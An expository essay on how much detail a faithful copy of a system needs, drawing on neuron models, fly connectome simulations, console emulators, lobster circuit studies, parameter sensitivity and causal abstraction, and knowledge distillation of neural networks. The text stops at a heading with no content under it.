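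Gerstner and Naud concluded in 2009 that simple models with adaptation can predict "all the predictable spikes". This is about right for the interneuron, but the models miss almost a quarter of the predictable spikes in the pyramidal cell, according to Gerstner and Naud's later figure.

The competition is also weaker evidence against detailed models than it appears. Nobody entered a detailed model before the 2009 deadline. One that arrived late, fitted with the best methods then available, would have come third. Gerstner and Naud suspect that detailed models are too hard to tune, which would be a problem with fitting and not necessarily with the detail. The experiment also suited simple models because the current went straight into the soma, so the dendrites had little input to process.

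In another part of the competition, experimenters injected current into both the soma and a dendrite 600 to 700 micrometers away. A threshold model won again, but it needed two extra equations for the dendrite.

### Inputs the model never saw

Later tests used many more cells. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted models to 645 neurons from the mouse visual cortex and tested them on a noisy current that they had not used for fitting. The plain leaky integrate-and-fire model explained 70.2 percent of the variation in spike timing, and the fullest of their five versions explained 77.6 percent. The plain model did far better here than in the competition, but Teeter and colleagues used a looser timing tolerance of 10 milliseconds, and the cells, currents and scoring also differed, so neither result is a general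 measure of the model's accuracy.

Adding detail didn't always help. Giving the plain model a more realistic reset and a threshold that jumps after a spike lowered the score to 67.7 percent. Also adding slow currents after each spike raised it to 75.9 percent. Teeter and colleagues could fit these versions to only about 254 of the cells, so some of the difference may come from which cells were included.

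Detailed models can fail on new inputs. Gouwens, Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, fitted models with realistic branches to 170 mouse neurons, using each cell's response to a steady current of one strength. Many of the models matched that response well, but their combinations of ion channels didn't work at stronger currents. In one example, the real cell fired faster as the current increased, but the model's firing rate collapsed above 170 picoamps because its voltage got stuck at a high level. Gouwens and colleagues fixed this by adding a strong current to the fitting procedure and penalizing any model that got stuck.

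Simple models have the same weakness. *Enhanced Sensitivity to Rapid Input Fluctuations by Nonlinear Threshold Dynamics* compares two integrate-and-fire models on six pyramidal cells. In one of them, the threshold also responds to the input. This model scored slightly higher than the other after fitting on similar currents (0.83 versus 0.76), and much higher after fitting on a different set of recordings (0.75 versus 0.49).

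According to Gerstner and Naud, Hodgkin-Huxley models can predict what happens when the temperature changes or a drug blocks some of a neuron's ion channels, but threshold models can't, because they don't represent ion channels. A modeler who wants to test an epilepsy drug probably needs a model with ion channels, even if a threshold model predicts the untreated cell's spikes equally well.

### Replacing a neuron with a trained network

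A modeler can also train an artificial neural network to reproduce what a neuron does, without writing equations for the neuron. The network usually learns from a detailed simulation, which can supply as many examples as needed. The network is then a copy of the simulation, so it also reproduces any mistakes in the simulation.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial neural networks to reproduce the spikes of a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), in *Dendrites and Efficiency*, report that a network needed five to eight layers to do this with millisecond precision. Removing the cell's NMDA receptors reduced this to one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). NMDA receptors are proteins at synapses that let in much more current if the voltage around them is already high, so inputs close together on a branch strengthen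 each other.

The depth of the network needed to match a neuron is often taken as a measure of how complicated the neuron is, but it also depends on which behavior the network has to match. In 2003, Poirazi and Mel found that two layers were enough to predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate. Predicting millisecond timing is harder and takes a deeper network.

Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, trained five kinds of neural network to predict the voltage of simulated neurons one millisecond ahead, given randomly timed inputs. Only the kind with a form of memory learned to spike. The other four predicted voltages below the firing threshold with varying success, but because spikes are rare, they learned to predict the average voltage instead of spikes.

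To use such a network as a neuron, you have to feed its predictions back in as input, so errors can build up. For a detailed layer 5 cell, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.999 with the true voltage when it was given the correct voltage at each step, and 0.83 when it relied on its own predictions. In the second case, 68 percent of the spikes it predicted were real, and it predicted 67 percent of the real spikes. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the copy will run on its own.

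Oláh and colleagues also tested the network on kinds of input it had not been trained on, using the simpler, single-compartment cell. When they varied the strength of the inputs, the network still predicted 91 percent of the cell's spikes, but the share of its predicted spikes that were correct fell from 84 to 69 percent. They had trained it with 8 excitatory inputs for every 3 inhibitory ones. At a ratio of 2 to 1, fairly close to the training ratio, its firing rates matched those of the simulated neuron almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). At 1 to 2, the match was looser (R² = 0.9).

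They also changed how the simulated cell's potassium channels respond to voltage. The network has no potassium channels to change, so they had to retrain its upper layers for ten minutes on new examples, after which it matched the altered cell well. Retraining is quick, but it requires a working detailed model to produce the examples, so the network can't replace that model in a search for the effects of new drugs.

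The network is attractive because it is fast. It simulated 100 milliseconds of activity in 5,000 layer 5 cells in 12 seconds on a GPU. By extrapolation, NEURON, the standard simulation program, would have needed about a week on one processor core. In *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, a commentary on the work, Davison and Appukuttan (2022) mention speedups of over 10,000 times but say that researchers still need to work out how much accuracy is lost.

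Much of a trained network's speed advantage depends on which NEURON simulation it is compared with. Oláh and colleagues needed 185 seconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity in a single layer 5 cell in NEURON. Verhellen, Beshkov and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask learning of a biophysically-detailed neuron model*, needed about one second with a different model of the same type of cell. Their networks predict the voltage in all 639 compartments at once. For 1,000 neurons, the fastest network was about 90 times faster than NEURON, but the most accurate was less than 3 times faster. Jaxley, which solves the neuron model's equations, is up to about 100 times faster on a GPU than NEURON on a processor core, so its speed is now comparable to that of the trained networks.

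The most accurate network of Verhellen and colleagues had a typical error of 3.78 millivolts. This is quite good by the standard of real cells, since the experiments behind the original model varied by about 5 millivolts. But the network failed to predict directly whether the cell would fire. They suggest reading the spikes off the predicted voltage instead, which looks workable from their examples, although they didn't test it.

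### From single neurons to networks

Small errors in single neurons might cancel out or grow in a network. The cleanest test is to build the same network with different neurons. Billeh and colleagues (2020) built two models of the mouse's primary visual cortex with identical wiring, one from detailed neurons and one from point neurons, which have no shape. The two models produced similar distributions of firing rates. That supports using point neurons for questions about firing rates, but similar distributions don't show whether the same neurons fired at the same times.

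In *Constructing functional models from biophysically-detailed neurons*, Duggins and Eliasmith (2022) compared networks built from four types of model neuron, ranging from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to a pyramidal cell with four compartments and six kinds of ion channel. All four types did comparably well at passing on a signal, multiplying two numbers, producing a steady oscillation and holding a value in memory.

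Duggins and Eliasmith trained the connections separately for each type of neuron, so their result shows that training can make up for differences between neurons. It doesn't show that you can swap the neurons in a finished network. This matters a lot for copying a brain, because the wiring comes from the animal and is supposed to stay as it is. Even after training, BrainFuse networks with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons handled noisy inputs better than those with integrate-and-fire neurons.

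### Two models of the fly

Shiu and colleagues' model of the fruit fly brain keeps the wiring but leaves out nearly all other detail. It has about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, taken from a map of a real fly's brain. Every neuron follows the equations in the worked example above, with the same threshold and time constants. The strength of a connection depends only on how many synapses it has and whether it excites or inhibits.

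In one simulation, Shiu and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and the activity spread through the brain to a few hundred others. They used simulations like this to predict which neurons take part in feeding, and tested some of the predictions in live flies. Surprisingly, this works without fitting individual neurons.

With no input, v and g stay at 0, so the model's brain is silent until someone stimulates it, whereas a real fly's brain is always active. The model is therefore better suited to tracing a strong signal along its path than to studying anything that depends on background activity, such as sleep.

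The second model covers only the fly's visual system and uses firing-rate units. The wiring map fixes its 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections. It has only 734 adjustable numbers, because neurons of the same type share theirs. Its makers trained it to detect motion in video. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) calls it FlyNet and notes that, after training, its neurons responded like those in three decades of fly experiments, which were not used in training. One of the model's makers also co-wrote that paper.

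Garcia-Duran and colleagues also tested networks with the same types of cell but without the detailed wiring. After training, one with exactly as many connections as FlyNet had a 2 percent lower error on the motion task. Networks without the real wiring were also less affected by almost all the disturbances they tried, such as noise and flicker. So, at least in this test, the fly's wiring isn't necessary for detecting motion and doesn't improve performance. It matters for fidelity, because only a model with the fly's wiring can be used to predict what a particular fly neuron does.

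One of FlyNet's mistakes is good evidence that it copies the fly faithfully. If a moving pattern switches between light and dark from one picture to the next, flies (and people) see it moving backwards. When Garcia-Duran and colleagues inverted an approaching object in this way, FlyNet's estimate of how likely the object was to hit it dropped sharply at every switch. They also designed surface patterns that make FlyNet miss an approaching object, and found that these disrupt the same motion signal. Experiments could test whether the patterns also make real flies miss approaching objects.

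Training alone did not make all of FlyNet's main motion-detecting cells prefer the correct direction, so Garcia-Duran and colleagues combined two trained copies and edited the weights for their tests. The wiring and the task narrow down how the cells can behave, but they don't determine every cell's behavior.

### How many of the details matter?

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that very few biological details affect which algorithm a brain uses. They distinguish between details that serve an algorithm and details that constrain it. For example, the way a manufacturer treats the silicon in a chip is vital to the chip but doesn't limit which programs it can run, whereas the size of its memory does. They place ion channels, dendrites, spikes, the rules by which synapses change and most other biological details in the first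 group.

The details they think do matter are mostly simple. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. For example, suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, a and b, each anywhere between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, they can fire at a + 1 and b + 1, which are never negative. If the neurons instead represent the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which can go as low as −1.41, both need to add 1.41 instead of 1. If energy use grows with the square of the firing rate, the unmixed neurons use 2.67 units on average and the mixed ones 4.67. Both pairs carry the same information, so using a separate neuron for each quantity saves energy. Experimenters do find many neurons in the brain that respond to one thing each.

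Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their best cases come from areas where researchers already have a good idea of the algorithm, such as the part of the fly's brain that tracks its heading. The algorithms behind vision are much less clear.

The main argument for modelling dendrites is that a point neuron, which adds up its inputs, can't do some quite simple tasks. Suppose a neuron should fire if either of two inputs is strong (2) and the other is off (0), but not if both are medium (1). With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, this requires 2w₁ > θ and 2w₂ > θ. Adding these and halving gives w₁ + w₂ > θ, so the neuron will also fire when both inputs are medium, whatever its weights. Deistler and colleagues trained a neuron model with a soma and two dendrites on a task of this kind, and it learned to fire only when one dendrite got a strong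 input.

Two layers of point neurons solve the same task, so one can argue that dendrites change how many units a brain needs and not what it can compute. This argument is good if the aim is to understand the algorithm, but it is less helpful for copying a particular brain neuron by neuron, because the copy would need extra units that correspond to no cell in the original. It is also unclear how often real neurons use their dendrites for such computations. Makarov and colleagues, who make the case for dendrites, acknowledge that recordings from living animals show far fewer isolated events in single branches than earlier work suggested.

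Zanichelli and colleagues regard the question as open. They list several things that might be necessary, including gap junctions (direct electrical connections between neurons), glial cells (which support neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change the responses of many neurons at once). Most models leave out neuromodulators. Their success so far doesn't show that neuromodulators are unimportant, because perhaps nobody has yet tested the models on behavior that depends on them, such as a hungry fly reacting to sugar differently from a full one.

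These tests also don't measure learning, so a model without learning rules could pass all of them and still be unable to form memories. Models in the 2009 competition had to predict the neurons' activity for 22 seconds, and the connections in Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain never change. Even the detailed model that Verhellen and colleagues copied has synapses of fixed strength.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling such questions in small animals first. They would record the activity of a worm, a young zebrafish or a fruit fly, then map the wiring and molecules of the same individual. Modelers could then test which of these details they need. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades, but they still lack much of the other data.

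## Testing which details can be removed

The plan of Zanichelli and colleagues for small animals is to build a detailed model and then find out which details it can do without. The same test works for any copy:

1. Start with the most detailed version you have.
2. Remove one detail, or make it coarser.
3. Run both versions on the same inputs.
4. Compare what the observer would record. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, put the detail back. Otherwise leave it out and try the next one.

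Step 4 should always compare against the full version, not the last simplified version that passed. Suppose the tolerance is 10 milliseconds and each removal makes a neuron model's spikes 4 milliseconds later. Each simplified version passes when compared with the one before it, but after three removals the spikes are 12 milliseconds later than in the full version.

The procedure is simple, and most of the trouble comes from reading too much into its results.

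### Wires that nothing seems to observe

AprVisual, a program that simulates the NES transistor by transistor, simplifies the console's netlist before it starts. It merges wires connected by an always-on transistor, deletes transistors that can never switch on because their control wire connects to ground, and drops duplicates. This cuts the netlist from 27,305 transistors to 26,775, only about 2 percent fewer, and from 15,164 wires to 14,723. The results stay identical to the last bit, as expected, because no input could make the deleted parts do anything.

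AprVisual's developer then tried to save time by not computing the values of wires that don't control any transistor, since nothing seemed to depend on those values. This gave wrong results.

The reason is that when a group of connected wires reaches neither ground nor the power supply, AprVisual gives the whole group the value of the wire with the largest capacitance, because that wire holds the most charge. Suppose a large wire D controls nothing and holds a 1, while a small wire W, which connects to D only occasionally, holds a 0 and controls a transistor. When the two connect, both become 1 and W's transistor switches on. If the program has skipped D, W stays at 0 and its transistor wrongly stays off. Fewer than 1 percent of the program's group calculations need this rule, so a short test could easily miss the error.

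Another attempt merged wires whose separate values nobody could observe from outside. An early version ran about 1.3 times faster, but the NES's screen went black. The developer blames latches, which are pairs of gates that feed each other. A latch stores a bit by resting with its first gate high and its second low, or the other way round, and its present inputs don't determine which. A simplification that treats the two gates' output wires as one, or works out their values from the inputs alone, loses the stored bit.

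A checksum of the processor wouldn't necessarily have caught this. A checksum is a short number calculated from a long list of values, and it almost certainly changes if any of them do. The NES's processor sends a lot of data to the graphics chip and gets very little back, so a program can go through exactly the same steps on the processor while the graphics chip draws nothing. The graphics chip also has more transistors, 16,794 to the processor's 10,946. The developer now requires any further simplification to match the full netlist wire by wire and to draw the same picture.

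Comparing every wire is a much stricter test than comparing outputs, and it is often too strict, because a good simplification may remove wires. But it finds errors early, whereas a wrong value deep inside a chip can take millions of clock ticks to affect the screen, and may never do so in the games tested.

A correct simplification may not make a simulation faster. AprVisual's developer wrote software that automatically translates the netlist into logic gates, one level above transistors. The translation was correct, but the resulting code was so bulky that it sometimes ran slower than simulating the transistors directly. After other improvements to the program, the merging that blacked out the screen went from speeding up the simulation to slowing it by 4 to 7 percent. So it makes sense to time a simplification before taking a week to check that it is harmless.

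### Details that make up for each other

Removing one detail at a time works best when each detail has a separate effect. In the Super Nintendo's video chips, the details affect each other. The chips have 52 registers that a program can write to and 12 that it can read. They also have hidden registers, called internal latches, that Near's timing tests couldn't reach. While drawing a line, the chips copy other registers into these latches. Nobody knows how many latches there are, and emulator authors have to infer what they do from the picture.

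*Full Throttle Racing* scrolls in some text by changing a register between roughly cycles 40 and 80 of each line. The text displays correctly only if the chip copies the lowest three bits of that register before the change. An emulator author can conclude that the copying happens before cycle 40, but not exactly when. Copying at cycle 0 would fix this game but might break another, and there are too many games to retest after each guess.

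On near.sh, Near compared the problem to an equation. Suppose x and y are the cycles on which the chip copies two different registers, and a game looks right only when 2x + y = 120. Then x = 30 and y = 60 will work, but so will x = 10 and y = 100.

Suppose an emulator has x = 30 and y = 60, and its author applies the remove-and-compare test by changing x to 20. The picture breaks, so the author changes x back to 30. This shows that x matters but not that 30 is right, because 20 would also have worked with a different y. To find the right values, the author needs a second test that depends on x and y in a different way. If another game looks right only when x + y = 90, combining this with the first equation gives x = 30 and y = 60.

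According to Near, the real chips have hundreds of such variables, and for some of them no existing game provides the second equation. Near's preferred solution was a custom circuit board that would hold the two video chips, set them to any chosen state and record the signals on their pins at every cycle. A computer could then run millions of tests without anyone watching a screen. Photographing the chips and tracing their transistors, as the Visual6502 team did with the 6502, would reveal the latches directly. In 2020, the available photographs were at 20x magnification, and Near thought tracing would need at least 50x.

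The same thing happens in nerve circuits. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity that drives part of a lobster's stomach. Their version has three model neurons, which fire in turn, and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens, about as strong as a synapse can usefully be. They also used five versions each of two neurons and six versions of the third, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

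A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, were all within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This tolerance comes from the variation among the lobsters themselves.

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features are also within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

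The circuits that passed had very little in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens, so some circuits work without any given one of these six. The exception was the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the working circuits. This synapse is also weak in real lobsters.

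Prinz and colleagues also tried a tighter tolerance. They picked three working circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others that matched each one within 10 percent on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and the strengths of most synapses still varied over the whole range.

A result from one circuit may therefore not carry over to another. A synapse that can be deleted without harm from one lobster's circuit may still be needed in another's. For the same reason, a model can match the rhythm closely with the wrong synapses.

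The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, not which ones lobsters have, so real lobsters may vary less. *Models Wagging the Dog*, by Nowotny and Rabinovich, disputes the conclusion and discusses whether a database of simulated circuits is the right tool for such questions. Prinz and colleagues point out that their circuits had to produce only one rhythm. A lobster's circuit also has to work under a range of neuromodulators, which could rule out many of the combinations. Still, some of the variation is real, because experimenters have measured severalfold differences between animals in the ion channels of the same neuron.

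Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that don't show in its normal rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons, which shifts the timing of the cycle. The size of the shifts reveals the strength of individual connections, so measuring them plays the same role here as the second equation.

### Damaging a 6502

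Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the Visual6502 netlist to test the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand. Neuroscientists often study a brain region by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent to each transistor in the simulated processor of an Atari game console. They forced the transistor to stay on and checked whether the console still drew the first picture of each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

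| Result of forcing one transistor on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the 3,510 transistors the chip is supposed to have.)

No transistor in the 6502 is specialized for *Donkey Kong*, because the chip's designers finished it in the 1970s, before any of these games existed. The transistors do general jobs such as adding, and presumably one game used a certain operation before showing its first picture while the other two didn't. Jonas and Kording call the finding that some transistors are needed for only one game "grossly misleading". A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells that an animal needed for just one behavior might well conclude that those cells specialize in it.

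The experiment also shows that passing a removal test is weak evidence that a part is unnecessary. Nearly 45 percent of the transistors made no difference to any of the games, but deleting all of them would probably leave a useless processor. Jonas and Kording damaged only one transistor at a time, and they tested three programs only up to the first picture. Forcing a transistor on also differs from removing it, because a stuck transistor joins its two wires and a missing one would leave them permanently disconnected.

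Some replies to the paper were about method. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argued that the trouble comes from damaging parts one at a time. They trained a small neural network to play *Space Invaders*, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Then they damaged its units and connections, one at a time and in combination.

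Unit 0 has a connection that feeds its output back into itself. Cutting that connection hurt the network more than cutting any other, but silencing the whole unit, which removes all 11 of its connections, did almost no damage. Perhaps the unit sends misleading signals without its loop, and the network works better with no signal from it at all. Someone who tested only whole units would have concluded that unit 0 was unimportant.

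To rank the parts more fairly, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value from game theory. You add the parts to the system one by one in a random order and measure how much each one changes the performance. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over many orders. For example, suppose a system has two parts, A and B, and works (score 1) if it has at least one of them and fails (score 0) if it has neither. Whichever part is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each part has a Shapley value of 1/2.

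| Test | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part from the full system | 0 | 0 |
| Add A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| Add B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | ½ | ½ |

If a system fails only when two parts are both removed, removing one part at a time makes both look unimportant. The Shapley value gives each part half the credit. By this measure, unit 0 was the most important unit in the network.

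The drawback is that a system with N parts has 2^N subsets, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders of the parts rather than testing them all. Damaging every pair of transistors in the 6502 would already take about 6.2 million runs per game. A Shapley value is also an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular set of parts can be removed from a copy. It can help in choosing which sets to try, but each chosen set still needs its own test.

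Other replies were about what to look for. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests driving small pieces of the circuit directly. If you control the inputs of one transistor and watch its output, you soon learn what it does. You can then do the same with a few transistors to discover logic gates, and after that with an adder. Benster says this is harder in a brain because nobody knows what the equivalent pieces are, or whether there are any. Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, recommend starting from a hypothesis. For example, someone who suspects that the chip does arithmetic can search it for circuits that add two bits.

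Jonas and Kording largely agree with both points. They say that damaging transistors would have taught them more if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor ran, and that knowing about adders would have helped most.

These objections matter less to someone who only wants a smaller copy, because damaging a part shows whether the copy still works without it, provided the tests cover the behavior that has to match. They matter a great deal to anyone who wants to replace a component with native code, as a high-level emulator does, because that requires knowing what the component is for.

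### Measuring which combinations matter

Many details are numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the rate at which a channel closes. For these there is a way to find out how details interact without trying every combination. You work out how much each output changes when each number changes slightly, and collect the results in a table called the Fisher information matrix. If the model has outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, and every measurement has the same random error σ, the entry for parameters a and b is

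F_ab = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂a) · (∂yᵢ/∂b)

where ∂yᵢ/∂a is the rate at which output i changes as a changes.

A small example is a quantity that decays through two processes with different rates:

y(t) = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t)

Suppose k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, and you measure y at times 0.5, 1 and 2 with σ = 1. The derivative of y with respect to k₁ is −t·e^(−k₁t), and the derivative with respect to k₂ is −t·e^(−k₂t).

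| Time | Output y | Change per unit of k₁ | Change per unit of k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.974 | −0.303 | −0.184 |
| 1 | 0.503 | −0.368 | −0.135 |
| 2 | 0.154 | −0.271 | −0.037 |

Squaring and adding the k₁ column gives F₁₁ = 0.301. The k₂ column gives F₂₂ = 0.053. Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding gives F₁₂ = 0.115. The matrix has two eigenvalues:

λ = ½ · [F₁₁ + F₂₂ ± √((F₁₁ − F₂₂)² + 4F₁₂²)] = ½ · [0.354 ± 0.338]

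so they are about 0.346 and 0.008. Each eigenvalue belongs to a direction, meaning a way of changing k₁ and k₂ together. The large one belongs to raising both rates, with k₁ rising about 2.5 times as much as k₂. The small one belongs to raising k₁ while lowering k₂ about 2.5 times as much.

If you move a small distance s in one of these directions, the outputs change by s·√λ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. You can therefore move √(0.346/0.0079) ≈ 6.6 times as far in the second direction as in the first for the same change in output. The outputs change little if one process speeds up while the other slows down.

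This table shows the effect of moving 0.1 in each direction. The last row goes further and replaces both rates with 1.39, the single rate that best fits the three measurements.

| Version | y at 0.5 | y at 1 | y at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (k₁ = 1, k₂ = 2) | 0.974 | 0.503 | 0.154 |
| Sensitive direction (1.093, 2.037) | 0.940 | 0.466 | 0.129 |
| Insensitive direction (1.037, 1.907) | 0.981 | 0.503 | 0.148 |
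| One rate for both (1.39, 1.39) | 0.998 | 0.498 | 0.124 |

The version with one rate is never off by more than 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.05 you could drop the second rate, and with a tolerance of 0.01 you would have to keep it.

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews many larger models whose eigenvalues fall off steadily over many orders of magnitude, each a fixed fraction of the one before. It calls such models sloppy. A few stiff combinations of parameters control nearly everything a sloppy model does, and the rest can vary enormously. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) puts the rough boundary at a smallest eigenvalue less than a thousandth of the largest. The example above has a ratio of about 1 to 44, so it isn't sloppy by that standard. A sum of 48 decaying terms is sloppy, according to *Extracting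 falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), but a flat plane fitted to data isn't, so having several parameters isn't enough to make a model sloppy.

Transtrum and colleagues explain that a sloppy model's prediction can be reliable even if most of the parameters are very uncertain, as long as it depends on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data. They also simplify models by pushing an insensitive combination to an extreme, such as zero or infinity, where a parameter drops out.

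The ranking depends on what you measure. If you measured y only at time 2, it would be 7.4 times as sensitive to k₁ as to k₂, because the faster process is almost over by then. At time 0.1, it would be 1.1 times as sensitive. The eigenvalues also depend on the units. Transtrum and colleagues point out that changing a rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies its row and column by 1,000, although the model's predictions stay the same. The usual remedy is to use percentage changes in the parameters, which lowers the ratio of distances in the example from 6.6 to 4.7.

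The calculation also covers only small changes around one setting, so it can't find working circuits whose settings are far apart, like many of those in the lobster study. It doesn't apply to details that aren't numbers, such as whether a processor finishes an instruction before responding to an interrupt.

More seriously, the merged version treats the two processes as identical. Suppose someone blocks the first process, as a drug might block one type of ion channel, and measures the second alone at time 2. The correct value is 0.018, but the merged version predicts half its total, 0.062, which is more than three times as high. It matched the total well because its errors in the two processes canceled out.

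### Swapping a value between two runs

Causal abstraction tests whether a simpler model matches the detailed system's internal causes as well as its outputs. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to Jonas and Kording, argues that matching inputs and outputs shows which function a system computes but not how. To run the test, you first state which value inside the detailed system corresponds to which value in the simple model. You then run the detailed system on two inputs and replace that value in the first run with its value from the second. If the correspondence is right, making the same swap in the simple model predicts the detailed system's new output.

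For example, suppose a system adds three numbers, a, b and c. The simple model is that it first works out S = a + b and then adds c. Here are two programs that might be inside the system, each with one internal value h:

- Program P works out h = a + b and outputs h + c.
- Program Q works out h = b + c and outputs a + h.

Both programs always give the right total, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. We can run each program on 1, 2, 3 and then on 4, 6, 7, and put the value of h from the second run into the first.

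| | h in the second run | Output of the first run after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Program P | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Program Q | 6 + 7 = 13 | 1 + 13 = 14 |

The simple model predicts what happens to P but not what happens to Q. One swap isn't enough to test this, though. If the second run had used 4, 5, 6, all three outputs would have been 12, and Q would have passed by coincidence.

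You can do the same with a processor. Suppose the 6502 has 5 in its register A and adds 3, while in another run A contains 40. An instruction-level model predicts that putting the 40 into the first run will change the result from 8 to 43. To test this in a transistor-level simulation, you would set the wires that store A to their values from the second run, let the chip settle and check whether it produces 43. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) compares the 6502 at three levels, as transistors, logic gates and instructions. The values of the registers and flags (single bits that record, for instance, whether the last result was zero) have to correspond across levels. Individual transistors don't have to correspond to anything in the instruction-level model, so it can leave them out.

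Researchers do similar experiments, called activation patching, on artificial neural networks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes patching as replacing the values at a chosen place in the network to test what that place does. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, objects that this repeats the mistake of the 6502 study by looking for patterns without a theory of which structures do which job. Seol is wrong to group patching with methods that only find correlations, because patching involves changing a value and observing the effect. But forcing a transistor on also changes a value, and that didn't help Jonas and Kording much. Patching is more informative when a simple model has already predicted a specific result, such as 13 rather than 14.

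It is hard to check whether such methods work on a real neural network, because nobody knows the right answer. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore uses networks trained to contain a known circuit while otherwise resembling ordinary ones. A method that claims to find circuits should find that one and reject false ones. *MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark with four tasks and five models for comparing methods that look for causal pathways or specific internal values. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* also tests against known answers. One of its systems is the 6502, which suits this purpose because every level of it is known. Jonas and Kording had recommended it as a testing ground for the same reason. For another system, the paper includes deliberately wrong abstractions, such as one with a cause and its effect reversed, which a good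 metric should reject.

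## Distilling a neural network: what the student copies and what it misses

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Swapping values between two runs tests whether a copy works like its original internally, but a student doesn't have to meet that standard. People distill when they want a smaller network, or when they can use the teacher but don't have its weights.

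### Scores, temperature and loss

In the standard method, each round of training has five steps:

1. Choose some inputs, such as a hundred pictures. Nobody has to label them, because the teacher supplies the answers.
2. Run the teacher on them. For each picture it produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible answer.
3. Convert the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(z_j/τ). The number τ is called the temperature.
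4. Run the student on the same pictures and convert its logits into probabilities q_i in the same way.
5. Calculate the loss, τ² · Σᵢ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i), and adjust the student's weights slightly to lower it. The loss is zero only if the two lists of probabilities are identical.

Suppose the teacher gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 0 for dog. At temperature 1, raising e to each logit gives 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so cat gets a probability of 54.6/63 = 0.87. At temperature 4, dividing the logits by 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which brings the probabilities closer together.

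| What the student trains on | Cat | Fox | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The teacher at temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| The teacher at temperature 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The label records only that the picture shows a cat. The teacher's probabilities also show that this cat looks more like a fox than like a dog, and a higher temperature gives that information more weight in the loss. A student with logits 4, 0 and 2 has the fox and the dog the wrong way round, but its top answer is still cat, so it agrees with the teacher on this picture. At temperature 1 its loss is (0.117 − 0.016) × 2 = 0.20, where the 2 is the size of its error on the fox and dog logits. At temperature 4 the loss is 16 × (0.307 − 0.186) × 0.5 = 0.97, nearly five times as much.

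A higher temperature isn't always better, though. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, explain that at very high temperatures every answer counts equally, including those the teacher considers almost impossible. A small student may then use up its capacity matching those unlikely answers, so a moderate temperature such as 4 can work better.

### Copying text instead of probabilities

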